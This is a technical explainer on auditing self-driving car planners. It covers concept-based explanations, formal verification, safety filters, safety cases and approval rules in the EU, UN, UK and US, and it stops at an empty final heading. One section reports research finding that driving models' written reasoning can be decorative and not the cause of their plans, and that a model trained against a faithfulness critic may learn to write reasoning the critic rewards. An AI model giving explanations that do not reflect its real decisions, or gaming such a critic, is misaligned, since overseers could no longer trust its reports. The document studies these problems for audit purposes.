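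Kenny and colleagues treated the concept "close to another vehicle" as active only above 94%, a threshold they derived from the track tests, so a reading of 80% counted as inactive. The dashboard shows values only for the chosen trajectory, although the planner compared 146 trajectories to choose it. A concept that is equally high for all 146 may not have affected the choice.

The guarantee also does not cover the whole car. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article on Motional's website, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist case in the same article is a counterexample, because the backup braked the car and no concept was involved.

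An auditor with write access can check whether the concept in a CW-Net explanation caused the decision and whether its name is accurate. For the first check, the auditor sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate and reruns the choice. If the car now keeps going, the concept was responsible for the stop. For the second, the auditor adds and removes stopped vehicles in simulation and records whether the concept's value changes to match. If an explanation passes only the first check, the auditor knows which value to investigate but can't rely on its name.

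### Whether the explanations help people

In the preprint's online study, 120 people saw re-creations of the three road tests and rated how far they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken first impression. Agreement averaged 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 among those who saw a generic one.

The *Nature* version replaces that study with two others. In one, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched videos of the road tests before and after seeing the explanations. Eight of the nine and 27 of the 30 moved towards the correct account of what the car had done.

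For the other, the team collected new videos on public roads in Las Vegas and analysed answers from 99 people. In surprising situations, people who saw the explanations did better at saying what the car had detected, why it had acted and what it would do next. The improvement was smallest for predicting what the car would do next, at 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 for what it had detected. In ordinary situations, the explanations made no significant difference.

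For safety reasons, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The team picked moments when the human drove as the planner might have. CW-Net's concepts therefore didn't cause the driving that participants were asked to explain. No cyclists appeared in the new videos, so the study used pedestrians instead.

These studies are evidence that a concept display can change what people believe about a car. An auditor needs to know whether the display is right. The studies can't establish that because the researchers supplied the correct answers and chose the scenes.

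### Planners that explain themselves in words

Some recent planners are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write one or more sentences of reasoning and output a trajectory. A model might write "cyclist ahead, wait for a gap" and then slow down. Developers often present this text as an explanation of the trajectory, and it seems to be the most readable kind.

Whether a model's text explains its plan depends on how the model is built. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, but the trajectory doesn't depend on the text. Here the text is a side output, like the Neural Motion Planner's detections, and it can match the plan without having influenced it.

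An auditor can find out more by changing the text and having the model plan again. The table lists four changes for the cyclist and what should happen after each if the text determines the plan.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | The plan gets worse where it needed the text |
| Replace it with "road clear, proceed" | The car no longer waits |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | The plan stays the same |
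| Erase the cyclist from the images and let the model write again | The text no longer mentions her, and the car no longer waits |

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses counterfactual tests, both editing the model's reasoning text and removing the object that the text names. According to the paper, existing driving evaluations don't directly test whether the content of the reasoning explains the trajectory. Removing the object can't show this on its own, because the text and the trajectory may each respond to the images separately.

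The clearest published result so far is negative. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two driving models by removing their written reasoning but keeping the images and the car's recent motion. The trajectories barely changed, and supplying different reasoning didn't reliably steer them either. *CausalDriveBench* calls the reasoning "functionally decorative" and concludes that these models produce it alongside the trajectory, not as a step towards it.

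Two models are a small sample, and an average over many scenes can hide exceptions. On a straight, empty road the car's speed almost determines the plan, so deleting the text would change little even in a model that relied on it at junctions. An auditor should run the deletion test on scenes where the right plan depends on something the text mentions.

It may not be desirable for a planner's written reasoning to control its plan. If replacing that reasoning with "road clear" made the car drive at a cyclist its cameras could see, the text would be a true cause of the plan and the model would be dangerous. A planner that ignores false text may be safer, but then nobody should cite its text as the reason for what it did.

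Other work checks whether the text and the trajectory agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines how to do this while the car is driving. This is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. To check "leave the cyclist plenty of room", a program has to find the cyclist, calculate the gap along the planned path and decide what counts as plenty. A failed check is a useful warning that something has gone wrong, but passing shows only that the text is a fair description of the plan.

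Developers can also train for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a model both for staying close to the human path and for reasoning that a separate critic network rates as faithful. A model can raise a reward like this by making its plans follow its reasoning, or by learning to write reasoning that the critic rates highly whether or not the plans follow it. The paper trains on American scenes and measures faithfulness on about 20,000 German ones, using a different procedure based on Google's Gemini model. This avoids the most direct form of the self-fulfilling check that Guo and colleagues describe, though the critic and the Gemini procedure could still miss the same errors.

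In the meantime, an auditor can use the text as a source of hypotheses. If the reason given in a model's text for slowing down is a cyclist, the auditor can remove the cyclist from the scene and check whether the model still slows down.

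## Formal proofs and safety checks while driving

A guarantee has to cover every scene of a given kind, but tests and searches examine only a finite number of scenes. To get a guarantee, developers can try to prove a property of the learned planner itself, or they can instead check each trajectory before the car drives it.

### Proving a limit on a network's output

Neural-network verification takes a range of inputs and calculates limits that the output can't exceed for any input in that range.

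Consider a toy planner with two neurons. Its input x is how far the cyclist rides from the kerb, between 0 and 1 m, and its output is the clearance the car will leave her:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

clearance = 1.85 − 0.4h₁ + 0.4h₂

The auditor wants to prove that the clearance never falls below 1.5 m. Over the full range, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, gives 1.45 m, so this attempt fails. But the network can't produce that combination, because h₂ is 0.5 when h₁ is 1. Splitting the range removes most of the error:

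| Range of x | Calculated lower limit on clearance |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 m | 1.45 m |
| 0 to 0.5 m | 1.65 m |
| 0.5 to 0.75 m | 1.55 m |
| 0.75 to 1 m | 1.55 m |

The three smaller ranges cover every position, and each stays above 1.5 m, which completes the proof.

Keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input works even better. Since h₂ is never less than x − 0.5, the clearance is at least 1.85 − 0.4x + 0.4(x − 0.5) = 1.65 m for every x. The CROWN family of methods uses straight-line limits like this one for each ReLU, a neuron that outputs max(0, …). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a widely used version that bounds many sub-ranges in parallel on graphics processors. The user supplies the network, the input range, the output limit and a time limit. According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), the verifier returns "true", "false"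 or, if time runs out, "unknown". An "unknown" is not evidence of a fault, because the planner may be safe even if the calculated limits are too loose to prove it.

### From one output to a whole manoeuvre

Each action the planner takes changes its next input, so a limit on one output doesn't show where the car will end up. The auditor needs reachable sets to determine that. A reachable set contains every state, such as a position and speed, that the car could be in at a given time, given any allowed starting state and disturbance.

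Suppose a pedestrian is standing 13 m ahead. The car's measured position is accurate to within 0.5 m, and its speed is between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s. A verifier has shown that the network will brake at between 5 and 6 m/s² in all the states the car passes through. The reachable positions and speeds are:

| Time | Speed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.5 to 10.5 m/s | −0.5 to 0.5 m |
| After 1 second | 3.5 to 5.5 m/s | 6.0 to 8.5 m |
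| At standstill | 0 | 7.0 to 11.5 m |

The car therefore stops about 1.5 m short of him or earlier, whichever values in these ranges are the true ones.

Nobody can compute the exact sets for a real network, so the tools calculate larger sets that contain them. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) show why this is useful in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. A million random simulations of a small drone following a fixed path produced only seven collisions, whereas the calculated set overlapped the obstacle straight away. That overlap could have come from the extra space in the larger set, so the seven simulated collisions were needed to confirm that a collision was possible.

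The padding grows with the network. For one planner with 756 neurons, the calculated set grew without limit although the trajectories stayed close together. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit for this kind of proof at a few hundred neurons, while planners that generate trajectories often have millions. They therefore verified a controller with at most 100 neurons that follows a plan the large planner has already made. For a drone with 12 state variables, the calculation took 36 minutes for one plan, so it has to be done in advance. They tested the method on a wheeled robot and simulated drones, not in traffic.

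### The largest driving networks

Proofs can cover much larger networks if they apply to single images instead of a sequence of actions. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified four camera-based steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. They controlled only the steering of a simulated car, which drove at a constant 20 mph in CARLA. A brief search found no proofs from 2025 and 2026 that covered a larger driving network.

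At many places along two roads, the researchers rendered a clear image and one with fog, darkness or low sun, and blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), for s from 0 to 1

The verifier then has to cover only one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels, so it can handle so many neurons. It calculates how far the steering angle can shift from its value in the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues averaged this shift over the lap and compared it with a limit of 0.84 degrees. A shift of that size, held for 1.85 seconds, would move the car 0.67 m sideways and out of its lane.

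The proofs agreed with simulated driving in ten of 12 cases, excluding clear weather, where the shift is zero by definition. In the other two, the method failed to certify a network that drove well, because the proof allowed the fog or darkness to vary in strength from place to place, which it never did in the simulations. The method didn't certify any network that left its lane.

The certificate limits only the average shift, so it does not prove that the car stays in its lane. On the second road, a shift of ten times the limit at one of the 133 places would add only about 0.08 of the limit to the average. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because a test on the worst single image rejected networks that drove well.

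Ghalan and colleagues also give an explanation for one result that doesn't fit the test conditions. A network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every foggy lap, although its average shift in full fog was 0.69 of the limit. The shift exceeded the limit only at an intermediate fog strength, where it reached 1.01, and they conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. But the car drove those laps in full fog, so a worse result in thinner fog can't explain why it left the lane. It may have drifted to positions for which nobody had calculated a limit.

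### Checking decisions with reachable sets

A self-driving car can also use reachable sets to test a decision during the drive. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model reads a description of the scene and ranks three decisions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". For each decision, a program calculates which states the car could reach while carrying it out and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. If this set becomes empty, the decision is unsafe, and the program tries the next one.

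On 800 recorded urban scenarios, at least one of the three decisions passed in 99.8% of cases, and an emergency plan covered the rest. However, the test used the recorded movements of other road users as its predictions, so the predictions were always correct. Lin and colleagues also left out the traffic rules, because many of the recorded human drivers broke them.

The padding in the calculated sets is safe in a proof that the car can't reach an obstacle. But it can make a check for a safe trajectory pass when none exists, because a set that isn't empty may contain only motions that a real car can't perform. The auditor should check whether the planner then found an actual trajectory inside the set.

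Hard rules can also conflict. In one scenario, a car approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s could safely slow down in its lane. The researchers then added three German traffic rules. One required a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the car was too close to restore that distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a reason. No permitted decision remained, so the emergency plan brought the car to a stop.

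### What the proofs assume

In the pedestrian example, the proof fails if any of its inputs is wrong:

- **Perception.** If the pedestrian is standing at 11 m instead of 13 m, the car can hit him. If perception misses him altogether, the proof doesn't mention him.
- **The vehicle.** On a wet road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the car can travel 14.3 m before it stops.
- **Other road users.** The example assumes that the pedestrian stands still. A proof for moving traffic has to limit what everyone else might do.

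Lin and colleagues set a generous limit of 12 m/s² on other vehicles' acceleration, but their guarantee covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules, so it may not cover a driver who runs a red light. Allowing for more behaviour also shortens the check's time horizon. In their closed-loop tests, the horizon was 3 seconds when the program used the most likely movements and 1.6 seconds when it allowed for every movement within the limits.

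An auditor should list these assumptions and the braking figures in the RSS formula beside the proof, and measure how often each one holds on the road.

### Checking each trajectory before the car drives it

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that network verification doesn't scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. It builds instead on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verifiable controller takes over when a complex one approaches an unsafe state. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) also recommends combining learned planners with formal safety mechanisms.

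A safety filter applies this idea to trajectories. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that calculates a safety margin, a fallback, and a mechanism that chooses between the planner and the fallback. For the cyclist, the process could run as follows:

1. **Generate.** The planner proposes plan C, which squeezes past her within the lane.
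2. **Test.** The filter calculates the margin for each hard rule. For clearance, plan C's margin is −0.7 m.
3. **Reject.** A negative margin on any hard rule rules out the plan, however much time it would save.
4. **Fall back.** The filter takes the next candidate that passes, such as staying behind her. If none passes, the car carries out an emergency manoeuvre, usually braking.

Bansal and colleagues add a step before the fallback. Their filter sends the constraint that the plan violated back to the planner, which gets one chance to propose a better plan.

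### DriveIRL's filter

Phan-Minh and colleagues built a filter into DriveIRL that checks whether the car could follow a candidate trajectory for one second and then brake at 2.5 m/s², with the braking building up gradually. The filter assumes that all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² and removes the candidate if the distance to the road user ahead ever falls below 1.5 m.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s and the candidate holds that speed. The car covers 10 m in the first second and another 23.5 m while braking, and the vehicle ahead stops in 14.3 m. The filter requires a gap of 10 + 23.5 − 14.3 + 1.5 = 20.7 m. If the vehicle ahead braked at 8 m/s² instead, it would stop in 6.3 m. The car would then need a gap of 28.8 m, or it would have to brake harder than in the filter's calculation.

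On 3,000 simulated scenarios, the filter lowered the collision measure from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating measure from 0.017 to 0.006. The progress score fell slightly, from 0.986 to 0.971. On the Las Vegas Strip, the safety driver took over twice for undesired behaviour in 11 miles without the filter and never in 8.5 miles with it, but these distances are too short for a comparison.

Filtering also affects what the scorer learns. When Phan-Minh and colleagues allowed possibly unsafe trajectories as training targets, the collision measure rose from 0.001 to 0.036. Turning the filter off in a test therefore doesn't show how the planner would drive if trained without it.

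### SafetyNet's fallback layer

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe a system from Woven Planet, a Toyota company, that checks the planner's single finished trajectory. The fallback layer rejects the trajectory if it fails any of three groups of tests:

- The car must be able to follow it, within limits on acceleration, curvature and jerk.
- It must obey stop signs, red lights and right of way, and stay on the drivable surface.
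- It must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users or come too close to them in distance or time.

After rejecting the planner's trajectory, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that keep speed, keep distance or make an emergency stop. It runs the same tests on them and picks the one closest to the original.

| Simulated events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
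|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback layer prevented 95% of collisions but made the car hesitate more. There was still one collision every 217 miles, counting any approach within 5 cm as a collision. Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with a safety driver, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time.

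### Aurora, Waymo and the end-to-end alternative

Two companies describe commercial systems that combine learning with hard checks. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) writes that the self-driving lorry developer Aurora encodes clear traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants that the system must always satisfy. Outside these rules, the system learns from expert drivers. Urmson expects that developers of purely end-to-end systems will eventually add improvised code to correct the output, for example to stop cars from rolling through stop signs as people do.

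Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. The model also outputs the objects, the road map and the "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on these outputs, an object the model misses could be missing from both the plan and the check. An auditor would also want to know whether the cars that drove past stopped school buses had this layer, and whether it contained a rule about such buses.

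Neither company reports a measured effect for its checks in these accounts, so the accounts are evidence only of what the companies intended to build.

The case for less structure is that dividing a system by hand limits what it can learn. Ghalan and colleagues, citing a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), summarise the argument that training the whole system together "avoids the errors that compound through separately trained perception, tracking and planning modules". They add that such systems are easier to scale. Vitelli and colleagues, who favour learned planning but keep a rule-based check, write that tuning costs by hand "is expensive and scales poorly to new geographies". Even Urmson accepts that "data-centric AI systems will outperform hand-engineered systems as computation becomes more available".

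Some of the evidence supports this case. SafetyNet's checks made the car more hesitant, and the three German rules left Lin and colleagues' car with no legal decision. But these problems come from particular rules, and they don't show that an unchecked network is safe. Waymo trains its model end to end and still keeps an explicit list of objects for its checks, so a developer can do both. A network that outputs only a trajectory is harder to check, because the filter needs a description of the scene from another source.

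### Why a checked planner still needs an audit

In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) explain the theorem that a valid filter keeps the vehicle safe whatever the planner proposes, provided that the vehicle starts in a safe state and the filter's assumptions hold. Auditing the planner might therefore seem unnecessary if a filter tests every trajectory.

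In their simulated races on a track with normal grip, the planner alone crashed in 45 of 60 laps, and no filtered car crashed. The researchers then lowered the grip by about 40% without changing the filter, so the filter's assumption about grip was wrong. The planner alone crashed in all 60 laps, and a filter that intervened late crashed in 10. A more cautious filter prevented every crash. These are preliminary results from small simulated cars, but they show that a poor planner can become dangerous again when the road differs from the filter's model.

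**Missed objects.** In the CW-Net road test, the backup system could brake for the cyclist only because perception had detected her. Bansal and colleagues reduce this dependence with a separate lidar detector that uses geometry instead of a learned network. It is certain to find an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance:

height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants depend on the sensor and the detection method. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, the detector would be certain to find a 0.4 m high person lying in the road only within 15 m. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car could stop in that distance only if it were travelling at about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) or less. At higher speeds, the guarantee wouldn't cover that person.

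The safety proof by Bansal and colleagues assumes that a safe action is always available, which may not be true by the time a rule is broken. Suppose a car passes too close to a cyclist. A filter that measures only the current gap rejects the pass when the car is already beside the cyclist. Braking then keeps the car there for longer, and moving away may take it into oncoming traffic. The filter therefore has to test the whole pass before the car begins it.

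Emergency braking may not meet the filter's standard either. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car brakes when no trajectory passes the check, but this braking lacks the assurance of a checked trajectory. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that the emergency fallback in a cruise-control system can itself violate the safety constraint. In SafetyNet's published failure case, the planner had already brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer leave a comfortable gap.

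A learned filter adds another network that has not been proved safe. In one test by Nath and colleagues, such a filter kept only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs safe.

With SafetyNet's fallback layer switched on, the simulated collision rate stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets developers put immature planners on the road sooner. But it is a problem for auditors, who can't tell from the low collision rate how immature those planners are.

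The final risk still depends on the planner's quality. SafetyNet's layer let through about 5% of the planner's collisions. If a better planner without the layer caused one collision per 1,000 miles, and the layer still missed 5%, the combined rate would be one per 20,000 miles instead of one per 217. The layer might miss more than 5%, though, because a better planner's remaining mistakes could be harder to catch.

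A filter also leaves everything outside its rules to the planner. DriveIRL's filter, for example, checks the distance to the road user ahead but not the sideways gap to a cyclist the car is passing.

### What to log when the filter intervenes

The auditor should ask the developer to record, for every intervention:

- the complete trajectory that the filter rejected, and the planner's score for it if there is one
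- the rule it broke, the size of the breach and the time at which it would have happened
- the scene as the planner and the filter received it, including the predictions for other road users
- the fallback, whether it passed the same tests, and how the car actually moved
- the start and end times, and the software versions of both the planner and the filter

If the planner can submit a second plan after its first is rejected, as in Bansal and colleagues' design, the log should include the first one too. A filter that removes candidates before scoring, like DriveIRL's, leaves no single rejected plan to log. The auditor can run the scorer on the removed candidates afterwards and count how often one of them would have been selected.

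When calculating the intervention rate, the auditor should count each stop as one intervention and report its duration separately, because a planner that makes ten plans a second can have 50 of them rejected during one five-second stop. Interventions per 1,000 km is a useful measure for the whole fleet. For a single rule, it is better to measure interventions per relevant encounter, such as per 100 cyclists passed.

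Sorting interventions by the rule broken can expose the underlying fault. Vitelli and colleagues reviewed theirs and found that the planner cut corners and didn't account enough for the size of large vehicles. It also sometimes failed to give way near traffic lights, a failure they traced to artificial disturbances in the training data.

The auditor should also score the rejected trajectories against the written objective and run them in simulation without the filter. Some will be harmless, which means the filter is too strict or its predictions are poor. An intervention log doesn't record breaches that the filter let through, so the auditor has to search ordinary driving records for them.

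The intervention rate can fall without any improvement in the planner if the developer relaxes the filter or moves the cars to easier roads. To compare two versions of a planner, the auditor should run both on the same scenes with the same filter. If the filter rejects 2 of the old version's plans per 100 cyclists and 6 of the new version's, the new version proposes unsafe passes three times as often, even if neither car ever comes too close to a cyclist.

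## Using audit results in a safety case and in approval

To get a car approved for public roads, the developer has to present filter logs, test scores and proofs as evidence in a safety case, which is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator or outside assessor then has to judge that argument. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes how Aurora's engineers build a safety case. They start with the claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divide it into narrower sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly.

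### One branch of a safety case

The claim "The planner keeps safe clearance from cyclists" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "On urban roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, the planner leaves a cyclist less than 1.5 m of clearance in fewer than one in 10,000 passes." The table divides this claim into sub-claims and gives an objection that would defeat each.

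| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The clearance term measures the right thing | The formula, the source of the 1.5 m figure, scores for human drivers | The term uses the planned gap, and the car drives closer than planned |
| The planner receives the cyclist and responds to her | Input logs; plans with and without her | The developer never configured the planner to take in cyclists |
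| The planner gives clearance enough weight | Switching points from paired trajectories, by speed and light level | The planner accepts much closer passes at dusk |
| A safe plan is available | The share of scenes whose candidates include waiting or a wide pass | In oncoming traffic, every candidate squeezes past |
| The car keeps the gap in traffic | 30,000 independent closed-loop passes without a violation, with the safety filter off | The 30,000 passes are versions of 30 scenes |
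| No common situation causes violations | A search that also finds deliberately planted faults | The search never made the cyclist swerve |
| The developer would notice violations on the road | The measured gap and software version for every pass | The car saves data only when it brakes hard |

The claim holds only if every sub-claim holds. The planner in the CW-Net road test would not satisfy the second sub-claim, even though the car stopped for the cyclist every time.

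The evidence can also support a narrower claim than the developer wanted. Suppose the planner completes 30,000 daytime passes and 600 night-time passes without a violation. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its violation rate is one in 10,000 by day and one in 200 at night. The assessor can accept the claim for daytime driving but refuse it for night-time driving until the developer has tested about 29,400 more night-time passes without a violation. Combining the two sets would hide this difference, because the combined limit is just below one in 10,000.

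The claims in a safety case also depend on whether a human operator is aboard. Beuse and Lieu explain that Aurora keeps a separate safety case for each situation. Without an operator, the claims about hiring and training operators no longer apply, and Aurora adds others, such as that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop after a fault. In the cyclist branch, a developer who had counted on an operator to correct close passes would have to replace the evidence about the operator with better evidence about the planner.

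### What the standards require of a learned planner

Three voluntary standards bear on this branch, and none of them sets a passing distance.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case. Beuse and Lieu say it is meant to provide a repeatable assessment of how thorough the case is. For a learned component, an assessor would check that the developer has considered problems such as gaps in the training data and unfamiliar inputs. The standard doesn't cover human-supervised road tests of prototypes, so Aurora had to write its own claims for those.

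ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a planner passes too close to a cyclist because training gave clearance too little weight. Under this standard, the developer sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduces the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and looks for unknown ones. The searches for rare violations help find these unknown hazardous scenarios.

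ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies specifically to machine learning in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish before there is agreement on a full standard. It requires the developer to turn a safety goal for the vehicle into requirements for the learned component, manage the training and test data against those requirements, and argue from the results that the component is safe enough. For the cyclist claim, the developer would have to show that the data contained enough passes at different speeds, on different roads and in different light.

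### The EU rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. A type-approval authority examines the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management and conducts or witnesses tests. The authority can't approve a vehicle based on simulation alone.

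The tests concern whole-vehicle behaviour. In the collision-avoidance tests, for example, a dummy cyclist crosses the lane at 15 km/h, rides ahead of the vehicle at the same speed, or rides straight on while the vehicle turns right across her path. The Commission also specifies when a vehicle must avoid a cyclist who moves into its lane. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, its published values follow this formula:

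required time to collision = v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2

Here v is the closing speed in m/s, 6 m/s² is the assumed braking, 0.1 s is the time to start braking and 0.3 s is the time to reach full braking. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the cyclist at 5 m/s, the formula gives 0.67 seconds, or a distance of 3.3 m. The car must therefore avoid the cyclist if she moves more than 30 cm into its lane while it is more than 3.3 m behind her, provided she was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

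The Commission gives no such figure for sideways clearance. It requires "appropriate distances" from other road users and compliance with national traffic rules. German rules require 1.5 m when passing a cyclist in a town. An auditor's clearance term would therefore have a clear legal basis in Germany but a weaker one in a country without a fixed distance.

Manufacturers must list every input and describe how it affects the system's behaviour, which is difficult for a network that takes in raw images. They must also analyse how the system makes decisions, but they don't have to hand over the planner's weights or a written objective. The authority can inspect the analysis, usually at the manufacturer's premises, and checks only parts of the argument.

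One rule concerns the objective directly. When the vehicle can't avoid putting someone's life at risk, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. A few track tests could hardly show that a system follows this rule, and a learned planner could acquire a preference for some people over others without anyone specifying it. An auditor with access to the scorer could test for such a preference by comparing the scores of paired trajectories that differ only in whether a child or an adult is at risk.

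The process audit covers how the manufacturer designs, tests, monitors and updates the system. A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years.

The Commission also suggests a non-binding limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the current limit on yearly registrations of each vehicle type, would take about four and a half years at 12 hours a day. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the registration limit, starting with valet parking at up to 30 km/h. For that use, the manufacturer itself specifies the safe distance from other road users, so an auditor has to check both how it chose the distance and whether the car keeps to it.

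### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, probably including the EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law.

UN Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026, although news reports described it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as legally adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

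Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, describes a regulatory system built around the safety case. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It supports this claim with simulation, track tests and road tests, and regulators audit its choice of scenarios. UN News (2026) adds that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria and that auditors must examine the manufacturer's safety management. These requirements do not specifically include inspection of the planner's objective.

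According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Approval will therefore depend heavily on how each authority judges the evidence. The working group has asked for permission to prepare at least two rounds of amendments.

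### The UK and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle and show that it is competent to do so. The Act doesn't require anyone to inspect the planner's objective, and leaves the detailed approval procedure to later regulations. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

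The term "careful and competent driver" is still open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply the similar UN standard. They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver or define the behaviour expected of it. For example, a manufacturer might compare the gap the car leaves when passing cyclists with the gap good drivers leave, or require 1.5 m every time. If good drivers often leave only 1.2 m, a planner that does the same could pass the first test and fail the second.

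The United States has no federal approval procedure for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, none of which sets performance requirements for the driving system. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, but federal rules do not require a planner inspection, a driving test or a process audit before release.

That may change. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the agreement are expected to start incorporating an adopted regulation into national law, or to give written notice if they can't. Streetsblog reports that in July NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. In October, NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN working group with a list of possible chapters, including safety cases and safety management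 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but the list creates no duties.

| Rules | Position in late 2026 | Inspection of planner's objective | Tests of whole vehicle | Audit of manufacturer's process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Not required; authority can inspect the decision-making analysis | Required | Required |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | No specific requirement in the published summaries | Required | Required |
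| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed; full system planned for 2027 | Not in the Act | Vehicle must drive safely and legally; methods left to regulations | Company must show competence; details left to regulations |
| US federal rules | No standard for automated driving performance | Not required | Not required before release | Not required |

### Judging behaviour or inspecting the planner

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU rules respond to systems that nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. The rules limit where a vehicle may operate, and their scenario tests evaluate its overall behaviour rather than how particular components work. Assessment continues through road testing and monitoring after release, so there is no clear line between testing a vehicle and putting it into service. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainties,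 and that members of the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment.

The suggested fatality limit supports the point about timing, since no manufacturer could drive 30 million hours before release. The contrast between behaviour and mechanisms fits the tests better than the paperwork, because an authority can also inspect the manufacturer's analysis of decision-making. How thoroughly authorities use that power matters more than the regulation's wording, and we can't learn that from its text.

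There are good reasons to judge planners by outcomes. A rule that required named cost terms would exclude many current planners, including some that drive better than planners with readable costs. Even where weights exist, they may not determine how the car drives. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA praises the UN rules as "strictly technology-neutral", though it represents parts suppliers and helped to write the rules, so it has an interest in keeping them flexible. The Streetsblog article, which takes the side of other road users, similarly argues that regulators don't need every line of software, but do need evidence that a vehicle recognises unusual situations, responds safely and lets authorised people intervene.

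The argument for inspection is that driving tests can miss faults, such as the missing cyclist input in the CW-Net test and the conflict between two rules in Waymo's software. An inspector could have found the missing input from a single scene, even if the car drove well.

The main weakness of inspection is that researchers have rarely tested whether its results predict how a car drives, so a regulator who demanded a table of weights might learn little from it. Many of the more useful checks, such as removing a cyclist from the input, test how the planner behaves. A regulator could require such tests for any design, which would keep the rules technology-neutral. For planners with no readable parts, the tests could use altered scenes.

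### The review of Aurora's safety case

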